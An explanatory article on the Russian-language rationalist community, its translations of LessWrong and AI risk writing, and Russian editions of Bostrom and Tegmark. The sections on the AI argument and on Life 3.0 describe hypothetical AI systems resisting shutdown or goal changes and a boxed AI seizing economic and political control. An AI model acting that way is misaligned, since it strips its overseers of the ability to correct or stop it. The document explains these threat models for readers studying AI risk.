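# The Russian-language rationalist community and the translation of AI risk writing into Russian

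## Background: LessWrong, its argument about AI, and its Russian readers

The Russian-language rationalist community is a loose network of people who read, translate and discuss writing from LessWrong, an American website about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Its members began to meet in Moscow in 2011 or 2012. Over the following decade they translated a few hundred essays, ran a venue in the city and printed 21,000 copies of a Harry Potter novel by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A "rationalist" here is a reader of LessWrong and related blogs who meets other readers to practise better reasoning; the term has little to do with Descartes or Leibniz. Many rationalists also take AI risk seriously, meaning the possibility that AI more capable than people causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction.

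### LessWrong and the Sequences

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped create the California non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he also ran a mailing list in the early 2000s, where other members often exasperated him by failing to think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and then withdrew to work directly on AI safety. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, hoping to find and train new researchers. LessWrong was therefore partly a way to recruit people for AI safety work from the beginning. The Russian volunteers who translated its essays on reasoning were passing on texts written partly for that purpose, whether or not they shared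 it.

The essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from the blog to start LessWrong, a site where readers could publish too. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day. Around 2013 many core members left for their own blogs or other projects, such as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Activity reached its low point in 2016 and 2017.

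Readers call Yudkowsky's essays of 2006 to 2009 the Sequences, or in Russian "цепочки" (chains). In March 2015 MIRI released them as an ebook of about 600,000 words, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Rob Bensinger's announcement of *Rationality* (2015) lists 333 posts in 26 groups, on subjects from cognitive bias and evolution to the use of words, quantum physics and ethics. Bensinger compares the older arrangement to a looping web, and anyone who translated the essays before 2015 had no standard order to follow.

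A common idea in this material is that a belief has a degree of confidence, and that evidence should change that confidence by the right amount. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem* illustrates this with a medical example. Suppose 1% of forty-year-old women at routine breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. The problem is to work out how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

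Most doctors, Yudkowsky reports from several studies, answer between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% of them get it right. Take 10,000 women. Of these, 100 have cancer, and 80 of the 100 test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 test positive as well. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are cancers, so the answer is 7.8%. As a formula, with C for cancer and + for a positive test:

P(C|+) = P(+|C) × P(C) / [P(+|C) × P(C) + P(+|not C) × P(not C)] = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095) ≈ 0.078

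A positive test is about eight times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, so it raises the odds of cancer about eightfold, from 1:99 to roughly 1:12. The usual mistake is to replace the original 1% with the test's 80%. If the disease affected only one woman in a million, a similar positive result would raise a woman's chance of having it to about one in 100,000. The same reasoning applies outside medicine. A person who thinks this way can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and act on that estimate, without believing that the catastrophe will happen.

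In his February 2015 preface to *Rationality*, Yudkowsky wrote that his largest mistake in the essays was not seeing that practice, rather than theory, was the hard part. He also regretted choosing grand abstract problems over everyday ones, and being ruder about ideas he thought stupid than he would have been by 2015. He still judged, from his impression of readers rather than any measurement, that the essays had helped "a surprising number of people a surprising amount", though not reliably.

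### The argument about AI

The team that runs LessWrong gives several reasons for the site's interest in AI. Rationality and AI both concern how minds work, and Yudkowsky's writing was part of the site from the start. Many members also want to improve the world as much as they can, and became convinced years ago that AI would matter enormously to humanity's future. The argument that convinced them runs roughly as follows.

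In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a machine's intelligence is no guarantee that it will be kind. People who warn about AI risk often start with this thesis because it is easy to assume the opposite. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a philosophy blog's discussion of his later book, argues that the range of possible minds is vast and that a machine need not share human beliefs and desires.

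Most goals, however, give a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down, even if it has no hatred or instinct for survival. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the whole case, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles, just as a wall is. Switching the AI off or giving it a different goal would leave the ball at the bottom, so it has reason to prevent both.

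A sufficiently capable system could also win such a conflict. MIRI's researchers compare it to Stockfish, a chess program that no human player can beat, and ask the reader to imagine the same gap in science, strategy and engineering. At a minimum, they suggest imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, or about two hundred years of thought every week. They grant that experiments and construction would slow such a nation down, but still expect it to defeat humanity as surely as a modern army would defeat a medieval one. Extinction could follow as a side effect, since people depend on land, energy and food that the system could use for other purposes.

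The system's goals must therefore be right beforehand. Engineers normally build something, watch it fail and repair it, but they may not get a second attempt with a machine powerful enough to resist repair. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. MIRI divides it into choosing a suitable goal and getting that goal into the system. It regards the second as the more basic difficulty, because training rewards visible behaviour without determining which goals produce it. The standard illustration is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well and produced people with a taste for sugar, which helped them eat well until junk food appeared.

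People who accept the argument give very different odds of extinction. MIRI's leaders put the chance above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has given estimates of 10% within twenty years and, in April 2024, of more than 50%. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russian volunteers had begun their translations more than a decade earlier, when far fewer prominent people shared the worry.

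The main objection, developed by Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that an AI would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might have other aims that restrain it in the same way.

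### A novel, a book and a movement

Many readers met these ideas through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a novel that Yudkowsky published free online in English, chapter by chapter, from February 2010 to March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, making it longer than the collected Sequences. In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt has married a scientist, and Harry arrives at the school of magic trained in scientific method, which he applies to spells. Notes with the chapters directed readers to LessWrong, and in a 2013 survey of 1,636 of the site's readers, a quarter had found it through the novel. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* cites a MIRI survey of donors who gave more than $3,000 in 2013, four of whom had first come across the institute through HPMOR. Russian volunteers raised money for a printed translation of the novel in 2018.

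*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) brought the argument to people who would not have accepted it from a blog or fan fiction. In it, Bostrom discusses how machines might come to exceed human intelligence, how fast that could happen and how their makers might keep control of them. The two theses of his 2012 paper form part of his argument. Along with LessWrong, the book became a main reference point for public discussion of AI risk. A commercial publisher published it in Russian.

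Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members count reducing AI risk among them. It overlaps heavily with the rationalist community. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though by 2020 the share had fallen to about 8%. EA never took hold to the same degree in Moscow. A team of five or six people started work after some meetups in 2016 but drifted apart because they lacked time and a common aim. "Earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, had little appeal because incomes were much lower than in the United States. EA affected the Russian projects more as a source of money, since one of its grant funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), paid for some of them.

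### The Russian readers and the record they left

The account of the Moscow EA team comes from *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, a retrospective posted on LessWrong in August 2018 by an organiser with the username berekuk. He had worked at the Russian internet company Yandex and then ran the community's Moscow venue, Kocherga. His post is also the best single source on the size of the readership at that time. The Russian chat server had more than 1,500 registered members, of whom about 150 were active in a given week and 50 wrote anything. LessWrong.ru, the volunteers' translation site, had 800 visitors a day, and the community's page on the social network VK had 13,000 followers. There were also regular meetups in Saint Petersburg and Yekaterinburg. These numbers suggest an active core of perhaps one or two hundred people and a much larger casual audience.

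He was asking for donations when he published them, which is a reason for some caution, although in the same post he is frank about the venue's monthly losses and his own record of overconfident forecasts. The main sources for this history are posts by the organisers and reports by the funders who gave them grants, so most of the testimony comes from people who had put work or money into the projects. Independent accounts are scarce. The English site's page on LessWrong in Russian, last updated in August 2023, is two sentences long, and Rice's timeline has no entry on Russia.

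The outline below relies mostly on berekuk's retrospective and on a comment that he added to it about 2024.

- 2011–2012: The first meetups take place. Users called Yuu and turchin are among the organisers.
- 2013–2014: The group meets at Yandex's office, and attendance grows from 8–10 people to 30–40, sometimes 50, while the English site is losing many of its core writers. By the end of 2014 a dispute and the departure of several key members set the group back.
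- September 2015: Kocherga opens to the public.
- 2018: Volunteers run a crowdfunding campaign to print HPMOR in Russian. By August it has raised $70,000.
- The COVID pandemic: Kocherga closes its physical space and continues online for about two years.
- From February 2022: After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members of the community leave the country, berekuk among them, and Kocherga's remaining activity mostly stops. About 2024 its organisers shut down the last chats and archive the website.

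## Translating the Sequences and AI risk essays into Russian

Translation was the Russian community's earliest work and probably reached more people than the meetups did. At first, individuals translated texts they liked and found somewhere to post them. Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes and helped organise the first Moscow meetups, was translating papers by Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the late 2000s, before LessWrong had a Russian site. These included Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, an early full statement of the case for worrying about AI.

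### Early translations outside LessWrong.ru

Two more of the early translations were of work by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the first half of the 2010s. His online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* has an incomplete Russian version. Its bibliography page, *Библиография* (2013), has a Russian title and an apology in Russian that the entry exists only in English, which was still the case in October 2022. Readers can do without a translated bibliography, since the works it lists are in English anyway. But readers of any of these translations soon need English if they want to check the argument against its sources.

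The other is a short article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), *Почему нам нужен дружественный ИИ* ("Why we need friendly AI"). Pavel Mokin's complete translation is on Bostrom's website. 2014 is the date of the English original, and the Russian may be later.

The article explains the "computing overhang", an idea that many short accounts leave out. Suppose computers keep getting cheaper while nobody works out how to program general intelligence. When somebody does, there will be enough cheap hardware to run a huge number of copies at once, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. Control of the future could then pass suddenly from people to machines.

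Muehlhauser and Bostrom also answer several objections. They argue that keeping a dangerous AI off the internet, as some people suggest, sets human intelligence against a superhuman mind, and that a rival team may be less careful. They use the orthogonality thesis to answer people who expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They disagree that it is too early to start work, because economic incentives favour fast development over safe development. A Russian reader could therefore get the main argument and some replies to its critics in a few pages, without having heard of LessWrong.

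### LessWrong.ru

Translating the Sequences was a much bigger job. In an early LessWrong thread, *Less Wrong in Other Languages*, one commenter wrote that people in Russia were "cherishing the similar idea" of a translated LessWrong, and proposed a language switch on every article, as on Wikipedia. At the time, volunteers were translating the Sequences into French, Italian and Spanish, but no project had more than a handful of articles.

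The Russian volunteers eventually had a separate site, LessWrong.ru. Yuliy, an early Moscow organiser, maintained it and the community's VK page, and was still doing so some years after he stopped going to meetups.

As of February 2023, LessWrong's user-edited list *Translations Into Other Languages* describes LessWrong.ru as a source of translated posts from LessWrong and from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's two blogs, Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. The list also mentions a full translation of HPMOR and a few single essays, from *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* to a cartoon guide to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. An earlier version of the entry used a Russian description meaning "translation into Russian of materials on rational thinking". Neither version mentions AI. LessWrong.ru did publish texts on AI risk, but its users presented it as a place to learn to think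 better.

The Russian collection was large compared with those in other languages. The same list includes a Hebrew site with the novel and four essays, and a handful of posts translated by German volunteers.

In August 2018, berekuk reported in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* that LessWrong.ru had a few hundred translated posts and that the community also had a wiki of more than 100 articles. The site had 800 visitors a day, while the Kocherga venue had about 1,000 visits a month. Glancing at a web page involves much less than spending an evening at a club, though, and berekuk gives no figures for what the site's visitors read or how many came back.

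It is less clear how much of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* exists in Russian. Berekuk's "few hundred" includes Slate Star Codex and other sources, so the site could have less than half of the book's 333 posts or most of them.

Members of a reading club at Kocherga seem to have worked through all six volumes. Their notes, *Клуб чтения цепочек в Кочерге* ("Sequences reading club at Kocherga"), open with a list of what to write down after reading: what members would now do differently, what was still unclear, what they disagreed with, and anything new or valuable. They took the notes in Russian, though some may have read the essays in English.

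### How volunteers produced a text

In the 2014 LessWrong post *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating "Smarter Than Us")*, a user called listic announced that volunteers had finished translating *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on AI risk by Stuart Armstrong. Listic now wanted editors who had not worked on the translation, and applicants had to translate the synopsis as a test. After the editing, listic planned to turn the text into a well-designed PDF. The work went through one person's email, and listic admitted that some of the test translations might have been lost there.

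The second appeal, *Native Russian speakers wanted (for proofreading LW texts, again)*, came from a translator with a MIRI email address, who asked native speakers to spend an hour or two reading a translated sequence and judging its quality. Readers would learn which sequence it was only after signing up, so that neither its name nor other people's opinions could influence them. The "again" in the title refers to an earlier request, in May. Both appeals sought editors and test readers rather than translators. Two posts are limited evidence, but they suggest that the volunteers found it easier to get a first draft than to get someone to check it.

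The choice of texts depended on translators' tastes and free time as well as readers' needs. EA Russia, a national group with five to seven committed organisers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, said in its October 2018 plans that translation was not a priority. But it was still translating the second edition of the *EA Handbook*, a collection of introductory essays, because a semi-professional translator had volunteered and the organisers thought this person would otherwise take no part in the movement.

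Readers can rate the quality of translations on LessWrong.ru. One of the site's longer AI risk texts is *Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ*, a Russian version of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The page for its source list has 147 references, nearly all in English. Nobody has rated that page, and it lists the three authors but no translator.

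### Choosing Russian terms

Translators also had to settle on a Russian word for each term, because most of the vocabulary of AI risk has at least two possible translations, and a reader who sees both may think they refer to different ideas.

| English term | Russian rendering | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| alignment | выравнивание (lining up, levelling) | Keeps the English image of bringing things into line | Brings to mind road surfaces and page margins |
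| | согласование (bringing into agreement) | Goes naturally with goals and values | Can also mean consistency, or official sign-off |
| | элайнмент (a borrowing) | Specialists recognise it at once | Means nothing to a reader without English |
| friendly AI | дружественный ИИ (friendly, as of a country) | Concerns whose side the system is on | Sounds a little official |
| | дружелюбный ИИ (friendly, as of a person) | An everyday word | Suggests a pleasant manner, which a dangerous system could also have |
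| bias | когнитивное искажение (cognitive distortion) | The usual term in psychology | Does not fit a biased statistical estimate |
| | предвзятость (partiality) | Plain, and suits an unfair judge or algorithm | Suggests taking sides, which many biases do not involve |
| | смещение (shift) | The usual term in statistics | Obscure outside statistics |
| superintelligence | сверхразум (a mind above ours) | Vivid, and easily forms an adjective | Can suggest a conscious being |
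| | суперинтеллект (a borrowing) | Matches искусственный интеллект, "artificial intelligence" | Has no comfortable adjective |

Mokin's translation of Muehlhauser and Bostrom uses дружественный for "friendly", and one sentence refers to making machines' goals дружественными к нашим интересам, "friendly to our interests". This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by the term, which describes a system's effect on people rather than how politely it behaves.

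Mokin translated "superintelligence" using both the adjective сверхразумный, which appears four times, and the noun суперинтеллект, which appears once. Mokin probably avoided making an adjective from суперинтеллект because it would sound like "extremely highbrow". But разум, the root of сверхразумный, suggests a conscious mind, while Muehlhauser and Bostrom say explicitly that a machine could take control of the future without being conscious. The Russian title of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* avoids this problem by using the ordinary term for artificial intelligence.

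"Alignment" is the hardest of the four. The article does not use the term, but it does discuss how to extract a согласованная utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them) from people's contradictory behaviour. Here the adjective согласованный means "consistent with itself". A reader who had learned the word in this sense could easily take согласованный ИИ, one way to say "aligned AI", for an AI whose goals do not contradict one another, even though such an AI could still have terrible goals. Translators can prevent the mistake by putting the English word in brackets the first time, though this makes the text harder for readers who do not know English.

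### A grant for translation

Volunteers did most of this work, but in January 2022 the LTFF gave Maksim Vymenets about $13,000 to translate AI safety texts into Russian for six months, or about $2,200 a month. For comparison, Kocherga spent about $1,700 a month in 2018 paying several receptionists and a full-time manager. The grant allowed one person to work steadily on long technical texts, which are hard to finish in spare evenings.

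It is unclear which texts the grant produced. It probably did not fund the Russian version of the Hendrycks overview, because that version's source list includes material from September 2023, more than a year after the six-month grant should have ended. Until someone can match texts to the grant, nobody can work out what each one cost or whether a paid translator did better work than the volunteers.

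### The argument over whether to translate

Some organisers doubted whether they should translate at all. Moscow's small EA team wanted to translate the *EA Handbook* in about 2016 and finished parts of it, but encountered arguments against translating it. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd 2018) later made a similar case. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had been studying how EA might spread in China.

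Todd worried most about what he called "lock in". First impressions last and articles stay online for years, so a bad first version in a new language could harm years of later work. For example, many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning to give, even though it had repeatedly said otherwise.

Translation also makes a bad first version more likely. The first Chinese phrase for "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology. Todd guessed that translating into French was relatively safe, and that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic translations should wait longest. Many of the English texts were also out of date, so translations would pass on views that their authors had since changed.

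Todd also doubted that a large audience was worth having. If one committed person puts in ten times as much effort as a casual supporter and uses it ten times as effectively, that person does as much good as a hundred casual supporters. He therefore advised organisers to begin with conversations, build a group of about 100 people, and test written material on them before publishing.

David Moss replied that most of this was an argument against mass publicity, and that a small group could use a translation without broadcasting it. He argued that if a book was out of date, people could translate a newer one, and that anyone worried about distortion should prefer a translation to the fresh local writing Todd recommended, because a translation stays closer to the source. Todd answered that in practice people who translate material then share it widely.

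An organiser from the Czech group raised the more practical problem that volunteers told to wait will find something else to do. People in new countries might also develop better versions of the ideas, which could then spread back.

The best evidence for lock-in came from Germany. A commenter from the EA organisation there reported that *Doing Good Better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, and a book on EA by Peter Singer had been translated into German, while much of the more advanced material remained in English. The public impression that EA is about donating to charity was then hard to change. This supports Todd's argument, but it also supports translating more, since German readers had the introductory books without the later corrections.

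Organisers in Russia could not really choose to wait. EA Russia noted that commercial publishers had published Russian translations of *Doing Good Better* and Singer's *The Life You Can Save* in 2018, the year of Todd's post. It also worried that the charity that had sponsored Singer's book might spread an inaccurate idea of effective altruism. If a first version will appear anyway, the danger of lock-in is a reason to publish a good one quickly.

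EA Russia, whose plans list Todd's post among their references, applied this reasoning to AI safety. Its organisers believed that Russian researchers did not yet see the subject as philosophical or hostile to technology, or at least had not said so publicly. Whoever introduced it first could therefore present it as a technical problem for mathematicians and programmers. The organisers planned to discuss the danger to humanity's survival only in follow-up conversations with individuals. This might well have made a better first impression, but it would have delayed mention of the main reason many of them thought the subject urgent.

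Todd's advice came too late for the Sequences, as LessWrong.ru already had hundreds of posts. In a later comment, he wrote that he had perhaps been too negative about smaller and culturally closer countries. He still thought the arguments were important for Russia, and still wanted a capable team of native speakers to build a community before anyone invested heavily. LessWrong.ru met part of that standard, since its translators belonged to a community that held meetings and discussed the essays, but it lacked the money and full-time staff that Todd had in mind.

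Another objection is that the readers who matter do not need translations. One commenter on *Tapatakt's Shortform*, a series of short posts by a Russian translator who uses that name, had translated the Sequences into Slovak and reported that the result was "nothing". The few Slovaks who came to a meetup had all found the community online without reading the translation. The commenter warned that people who can debate AI safety but struggle with English may hardly exist, except possibly for clever children. Another commenter replied that people who read English well may still prefer their own language outside work, when they may be most open to a new subject.

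The Slovak result does not directly apply to Russian, which has many times more speakers, and 800 visitors a day is not negligible. But the visitor count does not resolve the objection, because Berekuk did not report how many visitors could have read the originals, or how many went on to attend a meetup or work on AI safety.

### Machine translation and the site in 2026

When Russian readers first discussed translating LessWrong, machine translation was not good enough to replace volunteers. A commenter in *Less Wrong in Other Languages* called it "pretty worthless in this context". In another old thread, *Off topic Russian machine translation*, a user complained that Google Translate often did badly between Russian and English. Someone explained that the program learned from documents available in both languages and did poorly where there were few of them.

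In 2026 LessWrong.ru has a news page, *Сборщик RSS-лент* ("RSS feed aggregator"), that copies new posts from the American site in English. On 29 October it picked up two long ones in less than an hour and a half. The first discusses how reliable lie detectors would affect politics, and the second reports an experiment on how one language model passes a preference to another. Only the headings and dates are in Russian. Because the feed runs automatically, it shows that the site still works but not that anyone still translates for it. No group of volunteers could keep up with posts at that rate, but a reader who doesn't know English can now translate any of them with a program in seconds.

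A fluent translation can still be wrong. Tapatakt describes being misled by the Russian version of an AI developer's announcement about a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Tapatakt took the announcement for a promise about the coming two weeks and criticised a loophole in it, but the English original described a pause that was already over. The Russian sentence was grammatical, but it used на две недели ("for two weeks"), which with that verb most naturally refers to a pause that has just begun. Tapatakt concluded that the company had apparently published a machine translation without editing it. An editor comparing the two texts would probably have caught the mistake, which readers of the Russian alone had no reason to suspect.

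Human translators also change things that a program may leave alone. Around the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Tapatakt was translating the book's online supplement. One sentence of more than a hundred words warns that even if a researcher had studied an immature AI, decoded its mind and tested a theory of it, the theory's prediction about a superintelligence would still be untested. Tapatakt split it into six sentences. In English this would mean repeating "you", but Russian can usually omit the pronoun because the verb ending makes the subject clear. Tapatakt suspected that much English writing on AI safety has similarly overlong sentences, in which case a good translation may be easier to read than the original.

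These examples come from one translator and do not measure how often programs make such mistakes. They suggest that volunteers, who had trouble finding editors in 2014, are now more useful as editors than as writers of first drafts. A commenter in *Does translating a post with an LLM affect its rating*, a LessWrong discussion of translation with large language models, still recommends translating by hand anything the translator wants people to read. The commenter's suggestions for using a model include asking it for five versions of a sentence and combining the best parts, or writing a rough translation and having the model point out the awkward places.

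## Publishing Superintelligence and later AI risk books in Russia

Mann, Ivanov and Ferber, a commercial Moscow house known mainly for business and self-help books, published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Russian as *Искусственный интеллект. Этапы. Угрозы. Стратегии* ("Artificial intelligence. Stages. Threats. Strategies"). People who had never heard of LessWrong could now buy a book about the LessWrong community's main worry about AI in an ordinary bookshop.

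### The Russian edition and its title

Sources disagree about the year the Russian translation was published. LiveLib, a Russian site where readers list and rate books, gives 2015 and a different title, *Искусственный интеллект. Возможные пути, опасности и стратегии* ("Artificial intelligence. Possible paths, dangers and strategies"). Tatyana Sergeeva (2020), a master's student in philosophy at Moscow State University, cites the final title in her conference paper *Философия Ника Бострома* ("The philosophy of Nick Bostrom"), with 2016 as the year and S. Filin as the translator. LiveLib's entry probably dates from before the publisher settled on a title, so 2016 is the better date for the finished book. Neither source names a scientific editor, the specialist whom Russian publishers often hire to check the terms in a technical translation. Neither gives a print run or mentions reprints, so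 it is unclear how many people bought the book.

The earlier title was close to Bostrom's subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, but the final one replaces "paths" with "stages", which changes the meaning. Bostrom's paths are five alternative routes to a mind far more capable than ours: programming an artificial intelligence, copying a human brain in software, improving human brains biologically, connecting brains to computers, and linking people into better networks and organisations. Stages follow one another, so a reader who knows only the Russian title would expect a timetable.

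Dropping "superintelligence" makes the title less accurate, since AI is only one of the five routes to superintelligence and the term also covers spam filters and chess programs. The publisher may have wanted a phrase that customers already knew. Nash Format kept Bostrom's word in the title of its 2020 Ukrainian edition, *Суперінтелект*, as did a Polish edition that LiveLib lists from 2021, *Superinteligencja*.

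The advertising copy changed in a similar way. The English description, reproduced by the American bookshop Parnassus Books, includes the question of what happens "when machines surpass humans in general intelligence". The Russian description on LiveLib leaves out "general" and says only that machines surpass people в интеллекте, "in intelligence". The omission matters because Bostrom is concerned with machines that outperform people at nearly everything, not just at one task, as chess programs already do.

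The next question in the English copy is whether artificial agents will "save or destroy us". In the Russian, it is whether machines will help us or destroy the human race, which weakens the good outcome but not the bad one. In the English copy, Bostrom also lays a foundation for understanding the future, while in the Russian he "tells about" it in the "No. 1 book" on AI and its dangers. These differences suggest that the publisher was selling a popular forecast more than a work of philosophy, though they are not evidence about the quality of Filin's translation.

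### How commercial publishing differs from volunteer translation

A commercial publisher has to buy the rights before it can publish a translation. Agents usually sell rights separately for each language or territory. For Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to The Bookseller's *The Bodley Head signs urgent AI call to action*, an editor at that London publisher acquired the United Kingdom and Commonwealth rights from the agent Max Brockman, while another company published the book in the United States. A Russian publisher needs a similar contract for the Russian-language rights. Such contracts are normally exclusive, so volunteers could not legally have posted a rival translation of the whole of *Superintelligence*.

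The essays on LessWrong were free to read from the start, and a volunteer could choose one and begin translating it. Volunteer translations have less standing, however. LiveLib lists the Russian version of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* as a любительский перевод ("amateur translation").

Publishers also pay editors to do the work that LessWrong's volunteers had most trouble getting done. Listic had to appeal for editors in 2014. But volunteers can correct a mistranslated term on a website the same day, while a publisher has to wait for a reprint. Publishers must also recover their costs from buyers, whereas LessWrong.ru is free to read. The Bulgarian edition of *Superintelligence*, which Iztok-Zapad published in 2018, cost 35 leva, or about €18.

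Neither LiveLib nor Sergeeva credits anyone from the rationalist community with a part in the Russian *Superintelligence*. Somebody may have advised the publisher informally, but there is no evidence of it. At least one reader used both the publisher's work and the volunteers'. Sergeeva, a student at Russia's best-known university, lists only two works in her paper's bibliography, Bostrom's book and Alexey Turchin's translation of Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a factor in global risk. Turchin was an organiser of the first Moscow meetups.

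### Academic readers and ordinary ones

Sergeeva gave her paper in the section on the history of foreign philosophy at Lomonosov 2020, the university's conference for students and young researchers. The one-page paper explains Bostrom without criticising him. An AI's weakness in its early years may be misleading, she writes, because in one of his scenarios it could close a large gap with human intelligence very quickly. After that, people could control it no better than animals can control people. People should therefore think in advance about how to make development smoother, and should solve what she calls the problem of transferring values before they let a machine make important economic or political decisions. She adds that Bostrom wants a great deal of preparatory work done before anyone switches on a superintelligent system, not a freeze on research.

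This is a fair summary of Bostrom's position in 2014, and she evidently took the book seriously. One student's paper does not show that professors taught the book or that AI researchers accepted it.

Academics outside Russia also wrote about Bostrom in Russian. Sagikyzy, Savchuk and Ryakova (2021), who work at two universities in Kazakhstan, published *Будущее человека и человечества в философии Ника Бострома* ("The future of man and mankind in the philosophy of Nick Bostrom") in a philosophy journal in Almaty. They introduce him as a futurologist and a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Readers introduced to him this way may see his warning about AI as one speculation among many, whereas the rationalists saw a problem that people should start working on immediately.

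Ordinary readers were moderately positive. The 116 ratings on Bostrom's LiveLib author page average 3.9 out of 5, with 27 fives, 54 fours, 27 threes, seven twos and a single one. However, these ratings cover all six of his listed books, and people who rate a book of this kind are probably more interested in the subject than most.

### Life 3.0 and the argument from limits

The next major book on the subject was *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Moscow publisher AST published it in 2019 under its Corpus imprint, translated by D. Bayuk. In Tegmark's scheme, Life 1.0 is biological and can only evolve. Life 2.0, which includes people, can redesign much of its own "software" by learning, and Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well.

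Vladimir Smolin (2020) reviewed the book in the Russian journal *Epistemology & Philosophy of Science*, under the title *Перспективы человека в эпоху технологической сингулярности* ("The prospects of mankind in the era of technological singularity"). His review is a rare detailed response to this literature from a researcher at a Russian technical institute, the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. He enjoyed the book and took its central question seriously, but he thought Tegmark was better at interesting readers in problems than at solving them.

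Tegmark opens with a story about a research group, the Omega team, that secretly builds a machine with general intelligence. The team keeps it off the internet, checks everything that goes in or out, and uses it to take over the world economy and then politics. Smolin points out that the story depends on three unstated assumptions: that one corporation can obtain enough computing power, that the internet contains enough information to train the machine, and that the first version works so well that nobody has to repair it. He also doubts that the team could follow what the machine was doing to its own code, since it is supposed to be several orders of magnitude better than people at every task.

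Smolin also raises philosophical objections. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals, and also says that lifeless matter has goals, such as reaching a state of minimum energy. Smolin asks whether a galaxy is intelligent, since it achieves something complicated when it settles into such a state. He also criticizes the definition of consciousness as subjective experience, which he compares to the equation x = y with both quantities unknown.

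Smolin also thinks that Tegmark's cosmic timescale distracts from more urgent matters. Tegmark supposes that the chance of a nuclear war of mutual destruction is 0.1% a year, and works out the chance of at least one such war in 10,000 years:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Smolin argues that if the danger is anything like this, it is more useful to ask how humanity can survive the next ten, hundred or thousand years than how a superintelligence might settle other galaxies. On the same assumption, the chance of war is about 1% in ten years and nearly 10% in a hundred. He adds that such simple formulas do not apply to most of the book's other scenarios, because nobody has a yearly probability for them.

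The strongest sceptical argument in the review is against the "singularity", the idea that a machine able to improve itself would do so faster and faster without limit. Smolin writes that many scientists who think general AI is possible reject this idea. He agrees with them that something should eventually slow the machine down, because nobody has ever observed a quantity in nature that grows without limit.

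Bostrom's own account of the process makes it easier to see how far this objection goes. He treats the speed at which a system becomes more intelligent as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further:

dI/dt = effort / difficulty

Here I is the system's intelligence. Suppose the system does most of the work on itself, so effort grows in proportion to I. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate. The speed grows as I² only if improvement becomes easier as the system gets smarter, with difficulty falling as 1/I. The formula then gives infinite intelligence after a finite time, which, as the sceptics rightly say, cannot literally happen.

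A machine does not have to be infinitely intelligent to be dangerous, though. Tegmark accepts that physical laws set limits, and expects rapid progress to end in nearly complete knowledge of those laws. Smolin reports Tegmark's estimates that information processing could become at least 10^31 times as fast before reaching a physical limit. A limit anywhere near that high would not protect people from a dangerous machine.

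The sceptics can still argue that improvement will become difficult much earlier, perhaps around the human level, which would give people time to notice and correct mistakes. Smolin also writes that slow development could allow several competing systems to appear before the first one had taken over. The rule that nothing grows for ever cannot settle the matter, because we cannot tell from it where growth will stop.

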